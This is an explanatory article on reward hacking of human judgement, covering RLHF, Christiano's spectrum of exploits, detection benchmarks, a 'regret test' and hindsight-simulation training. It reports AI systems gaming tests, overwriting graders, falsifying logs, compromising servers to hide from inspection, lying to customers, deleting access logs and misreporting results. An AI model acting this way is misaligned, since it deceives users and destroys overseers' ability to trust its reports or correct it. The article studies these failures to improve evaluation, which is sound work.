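# Reward hacking of human judgement: from flattery to corrupted measurement

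## How training on human judgement can be exploited

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score without serving the score's purpose. It arises in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system makes attempts, receives a number called a reward for each, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. A program can compute the reward in chess from the rules, but no such rules exist for a helpful answer or a well-run warehouse, so the reward has to come from somebody's judgement. The person who gives that judgement, or the program standing in for that person, is the evaluator. Evaluators judge from what they receive, such as a page of text, a video clip, a test result or a log file. An AI system can therefore raise its score by producing a better outcome or by changing what the evaluator sees or believes.

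Developers still find this problem in their newest models. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, reported in September that OpenAI had found models fabricating information and hiding from testers. The problem may be becoming less common. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report in December that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a low rate of detected cheating is good news only if the detection works, which depends on how cheating gets past an evaluator.

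### The training loop

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the basic procedure in a 2023 workshop talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. For example, a system's job might be to make an online shop load faster.

1. The system, a large neural network, proposes an action, such as a change to the shop's code.
2. Engineers put the change into effect, because reading the proposal does not tell them whether it will work.
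3. Instruments measure the result: loading times, error counts, complaints.
4. People look at the measurements and decide how much they like them. Their verdict becomes the measured reward, the score that enters training.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the network so that it proposes more actions like the ones that scored well.

This is outcome-based training. The adjustment in step 5 depends only on the verdict in step 4, and the verdict depends on the instruments. If a change to the code makes the timer stop early, the reward rises even though the shop is no faster. The calculation doesn't include true utility, which is how well the outcome serves what people want, whether or not anyone notices.

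Christiano thought it plausible that enough training of this kind produces a system that weighs many possible actions, explicitly or not, and picks the ones that lead to the highest reward. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning pushes models in that direction. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tasks in which language models run code and handle files, compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a model from the same family that had additional reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, reports exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. The survey treats the comparison as only suggestive, which seems right for one model family tested under one protocol.

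### Why trainers judge outcomes

Trainers could judge how a system reached its decision instead of how the decision turned out. This is called process supervision, and it gives feedback on each step of the work. Outcome supervision gives a single judgement on the whole attempt. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical comparison of the two, classifies most learning from human preferences as outcome supervision, because people usually say which of two complete attempts they prefer without judging the individual steps.

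People can judge a system's steps only if they understand them. In a talk, Christiano imagined a world in which AI systems design factories, write most code and make most trades, with far more experience of each domain than any human has. The less people understand a decision, or the less time they have to understand it, the stronger the case for doing what the system proposes and seeing what happens. Christiano compared this to selecting an organism based on how well it does, while ignoring how it makes decisions.

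Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems, where people can still follow every step. They trained some language models with feedback only on the final number, which a program can compare with an answer key. Other models imitated human-written solutions or learned from human labels on individual steps. The approaches produced similar rates of wrong final answers, with 23.5% for models given outcome feedback and 22.3% for models that imitated worked solutions.

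Even when its final answer was correct, a model trained only on final answers made at least one reasoning mistake 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with step-by-step rewards. Both figures are uncertain because human raters did not always agree on what counted as a mistake. The rates were 2.1% and 0.5% for mistakes that two raters agreed on, and 22.8% and 7.1% for mistakes that at least one rater flagged, so the model with step-by-step rewards had the lower rate under either count.

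These models received full reward for right answers with wrong reasoning because the answer key covered only the final answers. The models did not hide the bad steps, but finding them took human annotators. After the researchers discarded about a fifth of the data as unreliable or ambiguous, 1,560 labelled solutions remained for training. Such labelling was practical for school arithmetic, but it is much less clear who would do it for a trading strategy that no human understands.

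### What a reward model adds

Even if people judge only outcomes, they cannot judge all of them, because reinforcement learning can require thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by training a reward model, a second network that predicts evaluators' ratings and scores outcomes in their place.

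The procedure was simple. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better clip. The researchers then fitted the reward model so that its scores would predict those choices. If $R(A)$ is the total reward that the model assigns to clip $A$, the predicted chance that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

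Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters make some errors even when the right choice is obvious.

With this arrangement, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices. Making those choices took a person less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 hours in simulation. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

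A reward model can improve on the labels it learned from. Uesato and colleagues trained some reward models only on whether the final answer was right, yet the models' predictions agreed more closely with human labels for the individual steps than with the final-answer labels. Training against such a reward model instead of the answer key cut the hidden reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. The researchers warned that this may be peculiar to their dataset.

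But a reward model can itself be wrong. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of what makes good play, and the player maximised that part. Gathering comparisons throughout training lets the reward model learn about new behaviour as it appears, and the researchers concluded that feedback has to continue as long as training does.

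Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, give the general form of the problem. Write $r^{*}$ for true utility and $\tilde r$ for the measured reward. The gap between them is

$$\Delta = r^{*}-\tilde r$$

and reward hacking occurs when training shifts a system towards outputs that raise $\tilde r$ while lowering $r^{*}$. Some gap is unavoidable, on their account, because every evaluator compresses a great many considerations into one score, and quite different outputs can end up with the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may both get full marks. Replacing the human does not remove the gap. An AI judge brings its own blind spots, and a program that checks final answers ignores how the system arrived at them. The survey also describes a pattern that earlier experiments found repeatedly: as training continues,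 measured reward keeps climbing while actual quality levels off and then falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### The robot hand

The best-known early case of a system fooling its human evaluators comes from the same 2017 project. OpenAI's post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object while evaluators watched through a camera. The robot moved its hand into the camera's line of sight to the object. From that angle this looked like a successful grasp, and the evaluators approved.

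The robot hand exploit worked because the evaluators themselves were mistaken, as they could not judge depth in the scene. It would have worked even if the reward model had predicted their judgements perfectly, so more feedback of the same kind would not have helped. That was the remedy for Pong, where the endless volley scored well because the reward model predicted the evaluator's preferences poorly. For the robot hand, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could see how far away the hand was, which stopped that particular exploit.

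Some of the robot's early movements happened to look like grasping and earned approval, so it could learn the behavior without any concept of a camera or of a person being fooled. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes most older exploits as accidents that a system stumbled on while exploring. It contrasts them with recent language models that often reason about how their work will be scored and then act on that reasoning.

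A case from November shows how much harder the evaluator's job has become. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 through environments that tempt models to cheat, and found a cheating rate near zero in almost all of them. Automatic graders flagged some runs as cheating, but the model's account of its work was so convincing that peralice first suspected bugs in the graders. The graders were right. The numbers in the model's account differed slightly from those in its code, but enough to matter. peralice spent only a couple of days on this work and calls the results tentative. As with the robot hand, the evaluator was at first misled by the evidence available, in this case a written explanation rather than a camera image.

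### Christiano's spectrum

In the 2023 talk, Christiano arranged such exploits along a spectrum from flattery to human disempowerment. The exploits are his, but the checks in the last column are inferences from how each exploit works.

| Exploit | What the evaluator sees | What really happened | Closer evaluation that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and deception | An answer that pleases and sounds right | The system told people what they like to hear, or misled them about the result | Time to reflect, and a check of the claims against an independent source |
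| Code written around simple tests | Every test passes | The code breaks the tests or makes them behave in an unintended way | Reading the code, and running tests that the system could not anticipate |
| False logs | Records of a deployment with no errors | The code changed how the logs are collected, or altered the logs themselves | Comparing the logs with records kept elsewhere, or inspecting the machine |
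| A compromised server | A remote inspection that finds nothing wrong | The system replaced the program through which people log in to the machine | Examining the disk from a separate, trusted computer |
| Human disempowerment | High scores that nobody can correct | AI systems have collectively taken control from people | None afterwards; the evaluation has to come before people lose control |

Exploits progress from flattery to corrupted measurement as evaluators put in more effort. Suppose evaluators begin by reading the system's own summary of its work. A flattering summary is then enough to earn the reward. If they catch on and start running tests, flattery stops working, but the system now has a reason to interfere with the tests. If they then wait until the code has been in use for a month and read the logs, it has a reason to falsify the logs. If they stop trusting the logs and connect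 to the server to look for themselves, the only exploit that still works is controlling what they find there. As Christiano pointed out, people often adopt a more extensive evaluation precisely to catch the problems that an earlier one missed.

The regret test is whether an evaluator's considered judgement, meaning the score they would give after a more careful look, would differ from the measured reward. For every exploit short of disempowerment, the considered score would be lower. Once evaluators are disempowered, the test has no practical use because nobody can change a score.

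When an audience member asked Christiano why a system would keep trying more and more dangerous things, he agreed that steady escalation is unlikely, so the table is not a forecast that systems will move through it row by row. If people eventually discover a falsified log and mark it down, then falsifying it was a mistake even if the system's only goal was reward. A penalty may teach the system to behave or to avoid getting caught, and Christiano did not claim to know which. The step to disempowerment needs further assumptions about how widely people deploy AI and whether many systems fail together.

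The spectrum also leaves out neglect. *EvalSafetyGap* lists under-investment in unmeasured qualities as a separate mechanism of reward hacking. An example would be a program that passes every test but is impossible to maintain. Nobody has tampered with anything, and the evaluator has seen nothing false, but a closer look would still lower the score.

### Two other ways to sort the same exploits

Christiano's ordering helps an evaluator decide how hard to look, but it is less useful to an engineer who has found an exploit and wants to know what to repair. Wang and colleagues sort exploits into four levels by the part of the system that fails.

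Feature-level exploits exaggerate surface traits that tend to go with high scores, such as length, politeness or agreement with the user. Representation-level exploits use a shortcut whose output looks the same as real work, such as guessing an answer and inventing a chain of reasoning to go with it. Evaluator-level exploits target the weaknesses of a particular judge, for example by including text that steers an AI judge towards approval. Environment-level exploits alter the tests, tools, logs or sensors that give the judge its information.

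This scheme is useful because different levels need different repairs. If a reward model favours long answers, its trainers can score length and content separately. If invented reasoning earns full marks, they can reward the individual steps. A judge with known blind spots needs regular updates as the model it judges changes. None of these measures would stop an agent from rewriting a test file, so someone also has to monitor what the agent changes in its environment.

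Wang and colleagues also present the levels as an escalation that comes with growing capability, but this part of the scheme is less convincing. Their table puts camera-angle tricks at the environment level, the last and most advanced of the four. The robot hand belongs there, yet it was the work of a simple system in 2017, and a second camera would have exposed it at once. False logs and a compromised server are at the same level, although they take far more work to uncover. So an exploit's level shows where to make the repair, but little about how sophisticated the system is or how hard the exploit is to find.

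Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, sort exploits by observable behaviour. They combined eleven public datasets, totalling 92,761 entries, under six labels: output style gaming, sycophancy, evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. They say the labels are not a scale of severity. They did this to compare detectors, which are language models that read a record of another model's work and estimate the probability of reward hacking.

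Labels of this kind reveal weaknesses that an overall score hides. The best detector classified more than 93% of cases correctly. Among the detectors that covered every source, the four strongest were right in 98% to 100% of reward-tampering cases, where a model typically overwrites the function that grades it. They were right in only 54% to 72% of environment-exploitation cases, such as altering a time limit so that a failing test passes. That category had at most 43 examples, so the exact figures are unreliable. There is stronger evidence that the same four detectors did worse, by 11 to 16 percentage points, on two collections of long, multi-step tool use than on the other sources. Agents in real use produce similar records, so a developer who relied on the overall score would overestimate how well a detector would work in practice. The detectors were inexpensive models, and stronger ones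 may do better.

The boundaries between the labels are partly a matter of convention. In one of the benchmark's examples, an agent playing the word game Wordle reads the answer from a file and then makes up plausible guesses. The benchmark classifies this as deception, though it could as easily be evaluation gaming, which includes extracting answer keys. RH-Detect classifies modifying a test as evaluation gaming, while Wang and colleagues classify it as an environment-level exploit. Anyone comparing rates of reward hacking across studies has to check what each study includes under each label.

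A more serious limit is that the detectors' only input is the transcript, so they miss anything about the state of the environment that the transcript doesn't mention. This isn't a problem for detecting flattery, which appears entirely in the transcript. But an agent that falsifies its logs or takes over a server is corrupting the kind of record that a behavioural label depends on. If it succeeds, the detector will classify a false account of what the agent did.

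## Deciding whether evaluators would regret a reward

In her 2024 talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, used a hypothetical case to show how feedback can reward something the user would have rejected with fuller knowledge. A user asks an AI assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system, replaces somebody else's reservation with one for the user, and reports success. The user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs up.

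### Measured reward, considered judgement and true utility

The measured reward is the user's thumbs up, and the considered judgement is what the same user would say after learning about the hack. True utility also includes the effect on the diner who arrives to find the table gone.

Any two of measured reward, considered judgement and true utility can differ. In the restaurant example, the measured reward is higher than the considered judgement because the user lacks a piece of information. Lack of time or expertise can have the same effect. Measured reward can also fall below true utility, as when a hurried evaluator rejects a correct proof because it is hard to read.

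Considered judgement differs from true utility when a closer look misleads the evaluator. Suppose the assistant also deletes the booking system's access log, so a suspicious user who investigates finds nothing. The user's considered judgement now agrees with the measured reward, and both are wrong. A closer look can even make a judgement worse. Someone might approve an accurate medical answer, then withdraw the approval after reading a mistaken popular article.

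People can record a first and second score, but they cannot measure true utility directly. The regret test therefore uses the second, more considered judgement as a substitute, and it works only to the extent that this judgement is closer to true utility than the first.

### Running the regret test

The test has four steps.

1. Fix what people wanted. Write down the request and what would count as meeting it before anyone reviews the results. Otherwise reviewers may drift towards approving whatever the system delivered. For the restaurant, the standard might be a table obtained by ordinary means.
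2. Choose the closer look. Decide what extra time, information or access reviewers will have, and give them the same for every output. It should include some evidence that the system had no chance to shape.
3. Judge again. The original evaluator, or someone applying the same standard, scores each outcome afresh.
4. Count withdrawals. The regret rate is the number of withdrawn approvals divided by the number of approvals reviewed.

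If reviewing everything costs too much, a random sample of approved outputs will do. Reviewing only the suspicious ones would inflate the rate.

Here is an invented example, with 100 outputs from a system before and after further training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at first | 80 | 90 |
| Upheld on review | 60 | 54 |
| Withdrawn on review | 20 | 36 |
| Regret rate | 25% | 40% |

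A developer who looked only at approvals would record an improvement from 80 to 90. But the amount of work that survived review fell from 60 to 54, so the extra training made the system better at getting approval and worse at the job. Samples of this size also give only a rough estimate of the change. If the two batches are independent random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point rise in the regret rate runs from about 1 point to 29.

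The regret rate can also rise while the system improves. If evaluators had approved 95 outputs after training and upheld 65 of them, the regret rate would have risen to 32%, but there would have been five more good outputs than before. The number of upheld outputs is therefore worth reporting alongside the rate.

Neither number includes good work that evaluators wrongly rejected. Suppose reviewers go back to the 20 rejected outputs in the first batch and find that 8 were fine. The system then produced 68 good outputs, and the evaluators missed 8 of them. A very strict evaluator could reduce the regret rate to zero by approving only the ten most obvious successes, but would then reject the other 58 good outputs. In training, those rejections would push the system away from things it was doing well, so reviewers should sample rejections too.

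"Regret" has a different, technical meaning in learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs improve with experience. In a common version, a learner picks one action $a_t$ in each of $T$ rounds, and its regret is the reward it missed by not sticking to the best single action throughout:

$$\text{Regret}_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t)$$

Here $r_t(a)$ is the reward that action $a$ would have earned in round $t$. This definition takes the reward as given and ignores whether evaluators would later change their minds about it. A robot hand that won full approval on every attempt by blocking the camera would have zero regret in this sense, but its regret rate would be 100% if the evaluators later watched from another angle.

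### Whether a safe proxy exists

Developers could skip much of this reviewing if they could find a measured reward that no system can exploit. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of what such a reward would have to be like. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward from following it. Two reward functions, with averages $J_1$ and $J_2$, are hackable if there are two available policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

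$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

If $J_1$ is the proxy (the reward used in training) and $J_2$ is the true reward, then switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ increases the proxy but decreases the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who cares about all three equally. Suppose the proxy gives a point only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy instead gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because cleaning fewer rooms never scores higher than cleaning more.

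But the proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic with a probability of 60% and otherwise does nothing earns 0.6 points and cleans 0.6 rooms on average. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns no points but cleans one room, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same score. (The paper's abstract omits the case of identical rankings.) A proxy that is simpler than the true reward and still ranks some policies above others is therefore hackable, unless it preserves the true reward's entire ranking.

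The proof is short if the system can toss a weighted coin at the start and stick with the result. If two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A weighted coin toss between these two policies can produce any average score in between. For any other policy, one coin weight matches its score under the first reward and one matches its score under the second. If the two weights differed, a coin weighted halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, making the pair hackable. The weights must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically. Policies with no memory of the coin toss need a longer argument, but the conclusion is the same.

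Considering only policies that score close to the best possible doesn't avoid the problem, but considering only a finite list of policies does, provided that the policies on the list differ in what they do. For any true reward, there is then a proxy that can't be hacked and is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

The theorem does not predict that training will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because one badly ranked pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never find it. The definition also treats failing to reward good behaviour the same as rewarding bad behaviour. A robot learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change and earn no reward for it, but that mismatch is not a concern. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe setting, then validating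 the policy before deployment. The regret test is one way to validate it, since it measures how often the trained policy wins approval it should not have.

### What happens as optimisation continues

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly a good proxy becomes unreliable as language models are optimised against it. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. When they optimised language models against the proxies, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

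They described the curve in terms of how far the language model had moved from its starting point. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. Let $d$ be its square root. For best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its highest scorer, the gold score followed

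$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it on up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they fitted a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

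*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in training methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model to exploit. The reinforcement learning curve also fit these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

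The most recent addition concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller holds back the gain. Once $K$ is well above $\log M$, moving further from the starting model brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation. By this formula, 500 times as much data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several of the tests, so the exact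 shape is less certain than the general message that returns diminish quickly.

These experiments all leave out the gap that the regret test is supposed to measure. The gold model's scores are correct by definition, so the only possible error is the smaller model's failure to predict them. That covers failures like the endless Pong volley, but not mistaken labels. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work and give the robot hand as an example. They also warn that their curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate a proxy, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do. Language models that reason about how their work will be scored are a good reason to take that warning seriously.

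### Judging advice after seeing the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of human error in *RLHS*. Much of an AI system's output is useful only because of what people later do with it. Someone who rates shopping advice at the end of the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the adviser has just been influencing that prediction.

Let $s$ be the state of the world after the conversation, such as which televisions have which features. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind, and let $EU(s,z)$ be the utility the user can expect, given how someone in that state of mind will act. The foresight value averages over what the user believes about the world:

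$$\overrightarrow{V}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The hindsight value averages over a prediction $P$ that does not depend on what the adviser told the user:

$$\overleftarrow{V}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a customer that a cheap television has 8K resolution. The lie raises the foresight value by changing the customer's beliefs $b$, so training on foresight rewards it. The customer then buys the wrong television, which lowers the hindsight value, so training on hindsight penalises the lie.

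Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and it would mean letting real people make bad purchases for training data. Liang and colleagues instead have a language model simulate the purchase and what the buyer discovers, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing this. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. The simulator can be wrong about the world without rewarding the chatbot for lying, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

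A longer simulation brings the feedback closer to the full consequences. If each later step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, and rewards range from $\underline r$ to $\bar r$, then stopping after $N$ steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 3.1 after ten steps, which is too loose to be useful. After fifty steps it is below 0.05.

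The researchers trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked a required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and gave the feedback for training. In a separate check on ten scenarios, its choice between two shops always matched the majority choice of 30 people.

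In one shopping experiment, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback got nearly perfect satisfaction ratings from the simulated customer, but its average true utility was −0.71. Training on feedback given with simulated hindsight lowered satisfaction but raised true utility to 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the simulator was the small chatbot's own underlying model, which supports the claim that a mediocre simulator is enough to remove most of the incentive to lie.

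The human study then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people. In each of ten scenarios, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used the one trained with hindsight. Participants had a requirement to meet, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

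| Average result | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returned the product) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly equal, so a shop that measured only customer satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer either. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility, and customers who were about to be disappointed rated it about as highly as the rest.

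"Regret" in this study means returning a product, so 0.64 is not quite the rate at which people withdrew their approval. A buyer might keep the wrong television to avoid the bother of sending it back. The fall in the average rating from 3.74 to 2.65 comes closer to the regret test, though an average doesn't show how many people lowered their scores. Few real tasks can be reviewed as easily and conclusively as this one, where participants only had to learn whether the product had the required feature and chose from a short menu of questions with answers prepared in advance.

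### When the evaluator's values have changed

In the shopping study, people wanted the same thing before and after they learned the outcome, but what people want can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned from training that soothing Alice's health worries leads to more satisfaction than nagging her about her diet, so it soothes her, and she ends up eating fast food with a clear conscience. She knows all the facts and is sincerely content, so she would pass the assistant on a regret test, even though her earlier self would have been horrified.

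In a second example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first one the system shows him at −100, but it changes his mind, and he rates each later one at +100. After three rounds the total is +100, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will do best by converting him. If Bob's final opinion is instead used to score every round, converting him produces a positive total even after a single round.

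That result is awkward for the regret test, which relies on retrospective verdicts. Carroll and colleagues point out that the case for retrospective evaluation assumes people's judgement improves with time, and that this assumption fails when the system being judged has influenced them. They say the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles optimising for people's final opinions, because raters judge the output after reading it.

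The regret test's first step, writing down the original request, gives some protection because a reviewer can hold the assistant to Alice's recorded instruction. But a person's original values can also be a poor standard. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a patient, Charlie, who initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life, so an assistant that helps him pursue his original ambition would make him miserable.

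Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's possible preferences should count. Every rule either rewarded some kinds of undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the person that could result would find the outcome at least as good as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, only inaction meets that condition. A developer cannot simply ban influence either, because tutors and therapists are supposed to change people.

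The regret test can't settle which Alice is right, but evaluators can use it to reveal the disagreement. One reviewer can judge the outcome against the original request, another can ask Alice what she thinks now, and a third person who never used the assistant can judge both. If the verdicts conflict, Alice's lack of regret is weak evidence that the assistant earned its reward.

### Bad luck and conflicting judges

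People also regret good decisions that turn out badly. Suppose a chatbot recommends a reliable television that meets all of a customer's requirements, and the set breaks within a month. The customer may wish they had never asked, although the advice was sound. If 5% of such televisions break, around 5% of customers would regret following even flawless advice. Conversely, someone who follows a reckless stock tip will be grateful if it happens to make money.

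In theory, the hindsight value deals with luck by averaging over many possible outcomes, but a human reviewer usually sees only one. Reviewers can be told both what happened and what the system could have known beforehand, then asked whether the output was good given what it could have known. This is better than hiding the outcome, which would remove the effect of luck but also the information that made hindsight useful in the shopping study. It also helps to have competent people do some of the same tasks. If their work has a regret rate of 5%, we should expect the same rate from an honest system, and only regret above that rate needs explaining.

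The regret rate also depends on whose regret counts. A paid rater applies the guidelines, a user wants the job done, and a developer has to think about everyone the system affects. Besides the errors individuals make about their own wishes, Dragan mentions the problem that people want different things. In the restaurant booking example, a ruthless user might still be delighted with the table after learning about the hack. That user's regret rate would be zero, while the developer and the displaced diner would both withdraw the reward. Some users also like flattery even after they notice it. A single regret rate averaged over all these people would be hard to interpret, so it is better to report one for each group.

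### When the closer look is also fooled

Liang and colleagues report a failure of their own method that shows how false or incomplete information can go undetected in review. A simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers qualified, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, believing that no other dishwasher was known to fit.

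The review in this training covered only the product that the customer bought. It would have confirmed that the racks were adjustable, so the customer would have had nothing to regret. By the study's formula, the purchase was worth 770/950, or about 0.81, so the loss was modest. But the chatbot fell short in a way that the review couldn't detect. Further training with the same review would not have discouraged this, whereas showing evaluators all three products would have. This is a mild case of the problem that arises whenever evaluators see only part of what happened.

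A second, deeper review of a small sample can show whether the first review was good enough. Take the 60 upheld outputs from the earlier example. If reviewers pick 20 of them at random, investigate them much more thoroughly and withdraw another 4, then about 48 of the 60 are likely to be sound. The estimated regret rate rises from 25% to 40%, although the system hasn't changed. If the deeper review finds nothing new, reviewers have some reason to trust the first, at least for the kinds of mistakes the deeper review could catch.

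### How much information is enough

Some philosophers define a person's good by what they would want if they were fully informed, which offers one answer to where this process of looking deeper should end. Richard Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed and rational version of you would want your actual self to want. This distinction matters because a wine expert might want an expensive bottle for themselves but advise a beginner who can't taste the difference to buy the cheap one.

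Theories like these explain why a considered judgement should carry more authority than a first reaction. Dragan gives the example of someone with an addiction, who may reward an assistant for feeding it and resent one that helps them quit. On Brandt's or Railton's account, the person's informed preference may well be for the assistant that helps them quit, despite their ratings in the moment.

Critics doubt that full information would make someone a reliable judge. David Sobel argued that a person can't gain first-hand knowledge of many different lives and then compare them fairly, because living one changes how the next one feels. Connie Rosati questioned whether someone transformed by so much information could still speak with authority for their former self. This is close to the problem with Bob, except that here the review itself changes the person. Carroll and colleagues treat such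 idealised standards as a "privileged" reward function, one chosen as correct and applied to everything. They see nothing wrong with that if the choice leads to good behaviour, but making the choice means taking a moral position.

Most uses of the regret test require much less than full information. The restaurant user only needs to learn where the table came from, and the television buyer whether the screen is 8K. Neither fact is likely to change what they care about. The philosophers' objections are stronger for systems that people talk to for months about their health, relationships or politics, where looking more closely is itself a long process that may change what the evaluator wants.

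## Testing for flattery

Flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy, means telling people what they like to hear even when this makes the answer less accurate or useful. It comes first on Christiano's spectrum because it requires no access to tests, logs or servers. All of it appears in the transcript, but a single answer rarely proves flattery because the user may deserve the praise. Evaluators have to check whether a user with a different opinion would have received a different answer.

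### How training comes to reward agreement

The usual explanation for flattery is that people comparing two answers choose the agreeable one slightly more often than accuracy warrants. A reward model trained to predict those choices scores agreeable answers higher, and reinforcement learning then makes agreement more common.

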